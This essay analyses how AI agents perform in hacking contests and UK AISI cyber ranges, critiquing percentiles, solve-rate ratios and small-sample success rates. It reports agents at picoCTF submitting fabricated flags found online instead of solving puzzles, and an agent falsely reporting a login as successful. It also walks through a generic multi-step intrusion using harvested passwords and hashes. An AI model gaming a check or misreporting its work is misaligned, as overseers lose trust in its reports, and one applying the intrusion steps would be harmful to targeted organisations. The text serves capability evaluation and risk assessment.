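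The paper emphasises the highest rank CAI reached during each contest. In AI vs. Humans, CAI was sixth when its operators paused it after three hours. They also stopped it after three hours of Cyber Apocalypse, when it was 22nd, and 837 teams had overtaken it by the end. CAI would certainly have finished higher if it had kept running. But a peak rank overstates the ability of any competitor that starts fast, because it is reached while the easiest puzzles are still available. At Airbnb, Claude fell from fourth to 39th even though nobody stopped it.

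The AI agent CAI joined Pointer Overflow, a 64-day contest with 635 teams, on day 51 and solved 44 puzzles in its first eight and a half hours. It finished 21st, with 11,500 of a possible 16,000 points after about 24 hours of work spread over 60 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that it would have scored all 16,000 points in about 80 hours, compared with the 31 to 54 days that the leading teams took. This estimate assumes that CAI would have solved the remaining puzzles at a similar pace, but the researchers also report that it consistently met puzzles that were hard to automate. The comparison also sets hours of computer time against calendar days, which presumably include time when the human players were asleep or at work.

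### NeuroGrid

The largest comparison of human-only teams and teams with AI agents took place in November 2025 at NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest where the two groups competed in separate divisions. Teams had 72 hours to solve 36 puzzles, which covered nine subject areas at four levels of difficulty. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives the main figures.

| | Teams with AI agents | Human-only teams |
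|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one puzzle | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one puzzle | 87 | 441 |
| Average solve rate, very easy puzzles | 42.6% | 19.1% |
| Average solve rate, easy puzzles | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Puzzles solved by the best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Hack The Box summarises the result as a solve rate 3.2 times higher for the teams with AI. To get this number, it compared the two groups on each puzzle separately and then averaged the ratios. If A is the share of active AI teams that solved a particular puzzle and H is the share of active human-only teams that did, then

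advantage = average of A/H over all the puzzles

This method gives a lot of weight to puzzles that few human teams solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one puzzle, and 6% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 6, so the advantage is their average, 4. But the average AI team solves only 2.2 times as many puzzles as the average human team (0.46 puzzles against 0.21).

More than half of the active human-only teams, 517 of 958, tried at least one puzzle and solved none. Only 33 of the 120 AI teams did the same. Leaving out all these teams multiplies every A by 120/87 and every H by 958/441, so the advantage becomes

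3.2 × (120/87) ÷ (958/441) ≈ 2.0

More than a third of the headline figure comes from teams that scored nothing, some of which may have left after looking at one or two puzzles. Among teams that solved at least one, Hack The Box reports overall solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

The advantage was also smaller among stronger teams, falling from 2.84 in the top quarter to 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%. If Hack The Box selected the top 5% of each group separately, the last figure compares six AI teams with about 48 human-only teams, so one or two unusual AI teams could have changed it noticeably. The advantage peaked at 3.89 on medium-difficulty puzzles and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. It ranged by subject from 1.68 in forensics, which involves reconstructing events from recovered data, to 5.15 in secure coding, where players repair faulty programs.

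By contrast, the speed advantage of teams with AI was larger among the top teams. Among teams that solved a given puzzle, those with AI were about 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%, by median time.

Hack The Box calls the event a controlled comparison, but it did not assign teams to the two groups at random. The AI division offered $50,000 in computing credits to its top three teams, and entrants had to connect an agent to the contest platform. People who managed that were probably more committed and more technically skilled than the average entrant in the other division. If so, some of the AI division's advantage came from its players. Hack The Box also sells training in security and in directing AI, so it has an interest in its conclusion that employers should train their staff in both.

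#### Human help and CAI's first place

The AI teams at NeuroGrid had "humans in the loop", meaning that people supervised the agents and could step in. The fifth-placed entrant, who goes by 0ca, writes in *Neurogrid CTF* (2025) that he solved no puzzle himself. He launched the agents, noticed when they stopped, and prompted them to try something else when they gave up. He began with a free model, which solved eight puzzles, and moved on to stronger ones as he became willing to spend more. He used Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, to solve five puzzles in what he calls a more interactive approach. Other teams may have intervened more or less, and the scores don't separate the agents' work from their operators'.

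Alias Robotics reports that CAI came first at NeuroGrid and won the top prize. CAI's first place was in the AI division, so this is compatible with Hack The Box's finding that the best team was human. CAI captured 41 of 45 flags. Some of the 36 puzzles had several flags, and a team that missed four flags in four different puzzles would have completed 32 puzzles, which is the score Hack The Box gives for the best AI team. The best human-only team completed all 36, so CAI would have come second at best on a joint scoreboard. The three puzzles that no AI team solved were two exploitation puzzles and one involving a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that cryptocurrencies use.

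Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also claim that CAI worked about 20 times as fast as people at NeuroGrid, but their comparison is between two AI entries with different resources and doesn't measure human speed. They write that CAI took 64 minutes to reach a score that took human teams more than 24 hours. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the competitor who took more than 24 hours is 0ca, whose team was an AI agent that at first ran on a free model.

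### Contests in 2026

In March 2026 Tenzai, a start-up that sells automated penetration testing (authorized attacks on clients' systems), announced that its agent ranked in the top 1% of contest players worldwide. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports that the claim covers six puzzle websites. Tenzai's chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, said the agent had outperformed more than 125,000 human experts but that a small group of exceptional hackers remained ahead.

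The figure is Tenzai's own, and it doesn't come from a single contest with the same puzzles and time limit for everyone. The 125,000 people are also probably not all experts, since anyone can sign up to such sites. Tenzai said that some of the puzzles had restricted solutions, but it is unclear how many of the others had solutions online. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the company has since won a three-month bug-finding contest with an open-weight model.

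Human teams increasingly bring their own agents. Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for companies' security teams, had 93 AI agent accounts across 54 teams in 2026. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had at least one agent account. How much the agents contributed to those rankings is unclear. Only 46 of the 93 accounts were active, so some of the leading teams may not have used theirs, and all the agent accounts together submitted 4.2% of the flags. That share would exclude any flags that players submitted themselves after asking a model for the solution.

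Fifteen teams solved every puzzle in the same contest in 2026, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, down from 26.1 hours in 2024. Hack The Box thinks AI is a leading cause of these changes but does not claim to have shown it, since the puzzles, the entrants and their preparation also changed.

A largely automated entry from Veria Labs solved all 52 puzzles and finished first of 688 teams at BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco. Fifteen other teams also got the maximum score, so the ranking among the sixteen depended on the order or the tie-breaking rule. Shapira describes how the Veria Labs system sets several models to work on the same puzzle in separate environments, while a coordinating program passes useful discoveries between them.

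An autonomous agent did much worse at Codegate, an international contest in Seoul in July 2026. *Mind against machine* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the organisers developed it with KAIST, a South Korean university, and entered it as a special guest. It worked on the same puzzles as the human finalists for 24 hours, according to 정, in *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*. The finalists were strong, as all 20 teams, from eight countries, had come through an online qualifier, according to 박 (2026), in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*. 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*, reported from the hall that the agent was seventh on the first afternoon.

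An AI agent competing in a hacking competition for the first time finished 18th. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, takes this as a sign that AI has yet to surpass people, but also reports that winning depended decisively on which AI models were combined. The agent therefore lost to people who were using AI themselves.

DEF CON changed its rules on AI in the same year. 이, in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*, reports that the May qualifier, with 686 teams, restricted and penalised using AI alone to solve puzzles. The 12 teams that reached the attack/defence final in August could use AI freely. Korean teams came second and third. Their results reflect skilled people working with unrestricted AI and include no separate score for the AI. Claude scored zero in the 2025 qualifier, but that model was several generations behind the current ones, so its score doesn't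 show how well they would do.

A smaller contest at the same conference tested attacks on cars and their electronics. AUTOCRYPT, a South Korean vehicle security company, used both staff and AI agents to win it against 83 teams. In its announcement, AUTOCRYPT (2026) says the agents looked for vulnerabilities in parallel while its researchers reviewed the findings and decided what to try next. The team solved every puzzle within the first 25 hours of the 50-hour contest.

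## What a rank in the top few per cent shows

A percentile is an entrant's place divided by the number of entrants, and both numbers leave room for choice. CAI was in 22nd place three hours into Cyber Apocalypse, when its operators stopped it, and 859th at the end. Of the 8,129 teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one puzzle, according to Petrov and Volkov. The same entry therefore has at least three percentiles:

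22 ÷ 8,129 = 0.3%

859 ÷ 8,129 = 10.6%

859 ÷ 3,994 = 21.5%

All three figures are calculated correctly. The first describes a fast start, when the other teams still had most of the contest left. The second gives the final result among everyone who signed up, and the third leaves out the teams that solved nothing. Petrov and Volkov report the last two, rounded down to 10% and 21%.

### Choosing the denominator

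The table applies the same calculation to other results from 2025.

| Entry | Final place | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | 10.6% of 8,129 | 21.5% of 3,994 |
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20th | 5.0% of 403 | 12.7% of 158 |
| Claude, AI vs. Humans | 30th | 7.4% of 403 | 19.0% of 158 |
| Claude, picoCTF | 297th | 2.8% of 10,460 | 4.5% of 6,533 |

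A fair percentile would usually lie between the figures in the two columns. It would leave out registered teams that never open a puzzle, since beating them proves nothing about an agent. It would include teams that try and fail, since an agent that does better has outperformed them. Most contests don't publish separate counts of these two groups, but NeuroGrid did. Of its 1,337 human-only teams, 379 attempted nothing and 517 tried without solving anything.

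Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mix the two methods, counting all 8,129 registered teams at Cyber Apocalypse but only 163 at AI vs. Humans. They report that CAI outperformed 99.04% of teams on average across five contests, based on its highest rank during each contest. The final ranks and field sizes in their table give an average of 94.4%. At NeuroGrid, one of the five contests, CAI competed only against other AI teams.

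News reports can add errors. IT Brief New Zealand gives 27% and 16% as the solve rates of the "top" teams with and without AI at NeuroGrid, but these are the averages for all teams that solved at least one puzzle.

Even an accurate count of active teams shows little about who was on them or how hard they tried. Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players, or just over two per team. Two students who play for an evening and a group of professionals who work through the night each count as one team.

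### Speed, ties and extra copies

Rank partly measures speed in most contests, because the faster team wins a tie. The four agents that each solved 19 puzzles at AI vs. Humans finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd.

Ties become more common when a contest is too easy for its best entrants. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of records from picoCTF, a contest run by their university, Carnegie Mellon. In 2021, the first team finished 5,150 points ahead of the fiftieth. The gap was 1,500 points in 2025 and zero in 2026. All of the top fifty solved every puzzle in 2026 and were ranked only by finishing time, so an agent in fiftieth place would have solved as many puzzles as the winner.

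Running several copies of an agent, as Anthropic did at AI vs. Humans, also improves its rank. Anthropic suggests that one copy for each of the 20 puzzles might have been faster still. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that AI developers often omit the cost of such results, and that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 allowed up to 30 attempts at some puzzles. A scoreboard doesn't record how many attempts failed before an agent found the flag. This distorts comparisons of skill but matters less for estimating risk, since an attacker can run many copies too, provided that the failures don't alert anyone.

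### Published solutions and selective reporting

A model can't have memorised the flags for new puzzles, but it may still have learned the usual techniques from thousands of published solutions. People learn the same way. Players who kept pace with the agents at AI vs. Humans told Petrov and Volkov that they knew the standard techniques from years of competing.

Old puzzles are a bigger problem, especially if the agent can search the web. At picoCTF in 2026, some participants told the organisers that their agents had found fabricated flags on public websites and submitted them without checking. They asked Kearns and colleagues to reverse their disqualification or get the websites taken down. These few cases are self-reported, but they show agents searching for answers instead of solving the puzzle. If a website had published the real flag, the same search would have earned the points.

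Companies can also choose which results to publish. Anthropic disclosed that Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier. If it had published only the picoCTF result, readers would have known only that Claude placed in the top 3%. A company that enters enough contests can also get a high rank through luck alone. An agent with a 20% chance of reaching the top 5% in any one contest has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of doing so at least once in five independent contests.

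Tenzai's claim that its agent ranked in the top 1% also depends on who counts as a participant. If the 125,000 people its agent reportedly beat make up 99% of the field, about 1,260 others did as well or better, and they could include most of the world's best players. If half of the accounts on these platforms had never solved anything, as at Cyber Apocalypse, the agent would be in the top 2% of those that had solved something.

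### Human entrants who use AI

When human teams use AI too, an agent is ranked against a different field. Kearns and colleagues found that the median time until somebody solved a hard picoCTF puzzle was between 40 and 340 minutes in the five years to 2025, and 5 minutes in 2026. The share of hard puzzles that teams solved rose from between 5% and 7% to more than 18%. The researchers couldn't observe which tools people used, but they infer that AI was the main cause because the puzzles were of similar difficulty and the fast solutions came as soon as the contest opened, whereas leaked answers usually spread later and among weaker teams. This is plausible, though it relies on the organisers' own judgement that the puzzles had not become easier.

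A player's percentile can fall without the player getting worse. In the same records, 84% of players who returned for a second contest before AI tools were common improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI held back some players' learning. But newcomers in 2026 solved four times as many hard puzzles on average as newcomers in 2021, so a returning player could solve more than before and still drop in the ranking. The 84% figure also comes from a single pair of years, 2021 and 2022.

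*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied how players worked with AI at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant with three Claude models. Beforehand, 80% of them expected to work with it by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask for a solution. Players typically ran the suggested commands and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions after reviewing them.

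Results depended heavily on how well people used the assistant. Players with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave it, and those with little succeeded in 27%. Some of the weakest players submitted the same puzzle repeatedly in the same chat, which worked only 13% of the time. One player with no background in security did much better by asking the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas and using the explanations in later questions.

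Tang and colleagues also gave the puzzles to autonomous agents. The best one scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place against about 43 human teams (a number implied by the paper's solve rates). The researchers conclude that poor prompting held players back more than the model's reasoning did. The comparison only partly supports this, because the agents could run commands directly and had up to three attempts at each puzzle, while the players had to copy text between the chat and their own computers.

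Afterwards, the developers of the best agent returned to the five puzzles it had failed and gave it occasional help. On one, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display. A person told it to study the program's code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. With such help the agent solved two more puzzles and reached 5,700 points, more than any human team. This is good evidence that a little expert help can rescue a stuck agent, but weaker evidence that an agent with such help would have won the contest, because the developers already knew which puzzles needed it.

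### Whether the contests still rank human talent

Some experienced players think that open, online Jeopardy-style contests no longer rank people by skill. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of TheHackersCrew, a leading international team, dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Teams could then easily write a program that started one copy of Claude for every puzzle, leave it running for an hour, and work on whatever remained themselves. Teams that refused to do this were slower, and organisers had almost no way to enforce a ban online. The essay calls the result "pay-to-win" because a team that can afford more tokens solves all the puzzles sooner.

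In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono blames the scoring. A team either solves a Jeopardy-style puzzle or it doesn't, so once agents can solve nearly all of them, the remaining differences come from luck and token budgets. His company, OtterSec, has set aside $100,000 for contests that measure how well a solution performs. In June 2026 he ran a trial in which teams took apart a shooting game and wrote programs to play it against one another. He thinks the scores reflected each team's effort well, but he doesn't know how to extend the idea to cryptography or websites.

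The fifty-way tie at picoCTF supports these complaints, at least for a contest aimed at students. The evidence that money decides the results is weaker. In Tang and colleagues' test, a run with Claude Opus 4.1 finished below two much cheaper runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the essay, AI still cannot solve everything in the hardest finals, but few people reach them and the qualifiers are easier. If the complaints are right, they also weaken claims about AI, because a contest that does not separate the best human players from the merely good ones cannot show which group an agent has matched.

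### The hardest puzzle and the cost of a success

A high final rank in a live contest is still good evidence that an agent can solve many well-defined problems with known solutions, including problems it has not seen before. It can usually do so quickly, and its owner can run more copies if they can pay for them. These abilities are useful to attackers as well as defenders.

The hardest problem an agent can solve and the cost of each success matter more for judging risk than its average performance. An agent can rank highly by solving many easy puzzles, but attackers already have ready-made tools for many easy flaws. To break into a well-maintained network, an attacker has to get past the hardest obstacle on the route, no matter how well they handle the easier ones. Claude, for example, finished in the top 3% at picoCTF only weeks before it solved nothing at PlaidCTF.

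CAI's record at the industrial systems contest run by Dragos is similar. It reached 10,000 points about ten minutes before the fastest human team but never solved a particular puzzle worth 1,000 points. Three human teams finished exactly 1,000 points ahead of it, so they had probably solved that puzzle. CAI's operators stopped it halfway through the contest, but by then it had scored nothing for more than three hours.

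Cost matters most to attackers who don't care which victim they hit. They profit if the average takings from a successful attack exceed the cost of achieving one, including failed attempts. The next table shows three of the agents that Tang and colleagues tested. The paper gives the first agent's total cost, and the other two totals are calculated from the paper's average costs for each type of puzzle.

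| Agent and model | Puzzles solved | Place against human teams | Total cost | Cost per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17 | 2nd | $95 | $8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 of 17 | 3rd | $57 | $5 |
| Proprietary agent, Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 of 17 | 5th | $420 | $42 |

The first and third agents are only three places apart, but a success costs about five times as much with the third. Costs also vary widely within a single run. The first agent solved all three cryptography puzzles for about 60 cents in total, but spent about $56 on five miscellaneous puzzles and solved two, or $28 per success. An average is therefore a poor guide to what a hard target would cost, and the cost per success has no upper limit for a puzzle the agent never solves.

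### Whether contests underrate or overrate agents

Petrov and Volkov argue that tests often underrate AI because the testers use poor scaffolds. They cite a test by Meta in which models exploited 5% of one class of memory flaw and 24% of a harder class. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, raised these figures to 100% and 76% by changing the scaffold. Another group spent five weeks improving an agent and raised its score on a set of picoCTF puzzles from 40% to 92% without changing the model. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 of 17 puzzles with the best scaffold and 3 with the worst.

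Tests of people who use AI can mislead in the same direction. RAND, a US research organisation, found in an earlier study that AI gave participants no statistically significant advantage on hacking tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to Claude Code with newer models, and it solved each in under an hour. The result shows that a finding about people using a 2025 chatbot can be a poor guide to what an agent can do in 2026, though it doesn't separate the effect of the newer models from that of greater autonomy.

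Those who think contests overrate agents point out that the puzzles are small, undefended and guaranteed to have a solution. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who make the boldest claims for CAI, concede that its victories "don't guarantee equivalent real-world effectiveness".

These two positions are compatible, because the first is about how well an agent could do at puzzles and the second is about what follows from a puzzle score. An agent could be better at puzzles than its rank suggests and still fail on a large, defended network. Researchers have repeatedly raised scores without changing the model, which is strong evidence for the first position.

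*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that puzzles miss abilities that matter on a real network. The researchers ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, their own ARTEMIS and an older one called CyAgent. On the Cybench puzzles their scores were almost the same, 48.6% for ARTEMIS and 45.9% for CyAgent. On a live university network of about 8,000 machines, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points for the flaws it found and CyAgent 19.4. The researchers attribute the difference to planning and organisation over a long task, which a puzzle on a single machine hardly tests.

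In the same test, only 55% of the flaws that ARTEMIS reported with GPT-5 were genuine, while eight of the ten human professionals made no false reports. In one kind of error, the agent took a web server's "OK" response as proof that it had logged in, when the server had sent it back to the login page. A contest would hide this weakness because its scoring system would reject a wrong flag immediately. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so even this result does not show how the agent would fare against defenders who were trying to stop it.

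## From single puzzles to whole networks

A contest puzzle usually ends with the first working exploit. On a company's network, the same exploit gives an intruder access to one computer, often with few privileges. The intruder then has to find out which other machines exist, which of them matter and how to reach them.

### What a network adds

Suppose an agent controls a receptionist's computer and wants files that belong to the research department. It finds a saved password for a shared drive. The drive holds thousands of documents, including a short backup program that contains the name and password of the account that runs it. Hours later the agent finds a research server that accepts this account, so it logs in and copies the files. A good contest player would find each of these steps easy. The hard part is noticing that the backup program matters, recording the password, and remembering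 it when the server turns up.

A player can learn where to look from a puzzle's description, if only because it comes with a single file. An intruder on a network has to find out which machine has a flaw, and trying everything is seldom practical. An agent that has collected 20 passwords and found 50 machines has 1,000 combinations to test. Many companies lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and each failed login leaves a record that a defender could notice.

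An agent's chances also depend heavily on whether it can recover from its own mistakes. If an attack has 32 steps, the agent has an 80% chance of completing each one, and the first failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is 0.8^32, or less than 0.1%. If the agent notices each failure and can try the step once more, its chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.2^2, or 96%, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.96^32, or about 27%. With a third try at each step, it finishes about 77% of the time. Real tries are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model that is somewhat better at noticing errors could go from almost never finishing a long attack to finishing it often.

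Evaluators test these abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines where an agent can safely try a multi-step attack. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from adapting public contest puzzles to building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple, were too unlike real systems, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

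### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI's experts arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain, so there is a complete route to the goal. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

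Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps of The Last Ones on average and never finished it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and was also the first model to complete AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in three of ten according to AISI's later post.

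#### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds half the time would manage three or fewer successes in ten attempts about 17% of the time, and one that succeeds 15% of the time would manage three or more about 18% of the time. Either model could easily have produced Mythos Preview's first result.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed success rate p, the number of attempts n and the constant z = 1.96:

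(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, p = 0.3 and n = 10, which gives

(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or from 11% to 60%

The table applies the same formula to the other results.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
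| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

All neighbouring intervals overlap. The older version of Mythos Preview finished three attempts and the newer one six, out of 20 between them. If they were equally capable, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better, though it probably is, since it also did something on the industrial range that no model had done before.

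The average number of steps completed separates the models more clearly than the count of complete attacks, because each attempt scores between 0 and 32 instead of a yes or a no. The average can also mislead, because some steps take longer than others. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the AISI paper that introduced the ranges, reports that the best attempt up to then had completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's researchers then estimated that those steps would take an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so the agent had done less than half of the work. The estimate for the whole attack has since risen to 20 hours, so the human times are uncertain.

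Mythos Preview's average also combines three complete runs with seven unsuccessful ones. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the unsuccessful runs averaged about 18 of the 32 steps each.

#### What a larger token budget buys

Models got further on The Last Ones when AISI gave them more tokens, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it ran out. According to the paper on the ranges, progress grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of steps. With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average, and with 100 million it completed about 16. A line through these two points is

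steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

Each doubling of the budget therefore added about 1.9 steps. This kind of improvement requires money but no skill.

However, extra tokens were a poor substitute for a better model. On this line, Opus 4.6 would have needed about 900 million tokens to match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million, and nearly 40 billion to average all 32 steps. The 40 billion estimate is probably too low, because the later steps take longer.

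### Zero Energy

By the spring of 2026 it was clear that The Last Ones would soon be too easy, and AISI began building harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these ranges, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not build in a route to the goal.

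The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes its defences, which AISI built with SpecterOps, a US security company. The network has separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, for the corporate side, management and research, so a corporate administrator doesn't automatically control the research installation. Staff accounts use single sign-on, administrators work from a dedicated computer, and the machines run automated protection software and sign or encrypt the traffic between them. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary for this point, the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

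AISI gave each agent a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords. The agent had to obtain the password hash of the chief administrator account in the research installation. Windows stores each password in a scrambled form called a hash, and on many Windows networks an intruder who has a user's hash can act as that user without learning the password.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
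|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Several news reports led with a time of about five hours, but that was the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

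The cost of a success fell by about 60% between two models that OpenAI released roughly ten weeks apart. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is sharper, and luck cannot plausibly explain the gap between 23 successes in 23 completed attempts and none. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it".

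AISI had also not seen agents work this way before. With no known flaw to look for, the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they had learned from different machines. They also built or repaired tools as needed. The work required knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. This answers one of the main objections to contest scores, which is that a puzzle always has an intended solution and the player knows that one exists.

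GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts show that it can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but they don't show what share of similarly hardened networks it could defeat. The Wilson interval for its success rate, 76% to 100%, applies only to further attempts on this one network, where a route that works once will probably work again if nobody closes it. Measuring the share would take many different networks, with one attempt on each.

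#### Conditions that helped or hindered the agents

AISI's published caveats are extensive. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each condition probably affected the result.

| Condition of the test | Comparison with an attack on a real company | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off | The public versions have them on | Easier |
| Protection software ran, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Many large companies employ a security team | Easier |
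| Some Windows protections were off, including Credential Guard | Many companies have them on | Easier |
| The machines' patches dated from before September 2026 | Careful companies are more up to date, many others are not | Somewhat easier |
| A router error gave access to internal services | An outsider would first have to breach an exposed machine | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Real networks are larger and untidier | Unclear |
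| The agents had no internet access and no human help | Attackers can use both | Harder |

The router error matters most for the claim that the agents broke in. AISI had intended them to start outside the network and first take over one of the company's exposed machines. The error let them make their connections look as if they came from inside, so they could directly reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise". Professional testers often choose it because a real intruder can get there through a deceived employee or a stolen laptop. The agents still had to obtain every password themselves, but Zero Energy is weak evidence about getting into a network from outside. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version of the range and test agents from both starting positions.

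Credential Guard isolates the login secrets that a Windows computer holds in memory, so an intruder who controls the computer cannot simply read them. AISI turned it off because it worked badly on the virtual machines in the range. Credential Guard would not have protected the final target, because it does not cover the database on the account servers where the administrator's hash is stored. But it might have blocked earlier steps, and AISI's results can't show whether the agents would have found another way.

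The effect of the network's simplicity is harder to judge. Fewer machines mean fewer places to search, but intruders in real networks rely on forgotten servers, careless passwords and employees who open attachments. AISI notes that a network without cloud services is unusual today. There is some evidence that models can also plan multi-step attacks in the cloud. In a separate project, AISI found a real configuration mistake that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Exploiting it required combining five steps, and one model found the whole sequence for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the mistake.

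AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do under these conditions, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or expert guidance would probably improve the results. But the findings don't set a minimum success rate against real companies, because several of the conditions made the attack easier.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and concluded that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI probably mean different things by "hardened", which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Many of Irregular's challenges require the model to find a way into a particular piece of software or hardware. A network contains many products, accounts and permissions, and an intruder needs only one combination of weaknesses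 that leads to the goal.

#### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help.

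The reasoning is that many companies are less careful than the designers of Zero Energy were. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as noting that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC sees a great deal of British companies' security, so its opinion deserves weight, but this is an expert's estimate that AISI did not test. It also assumes that an attacker can use such a model without its safeguards. Haigh expects that to become easier during 2027, when he thinks open-weight models will have similar abilities.

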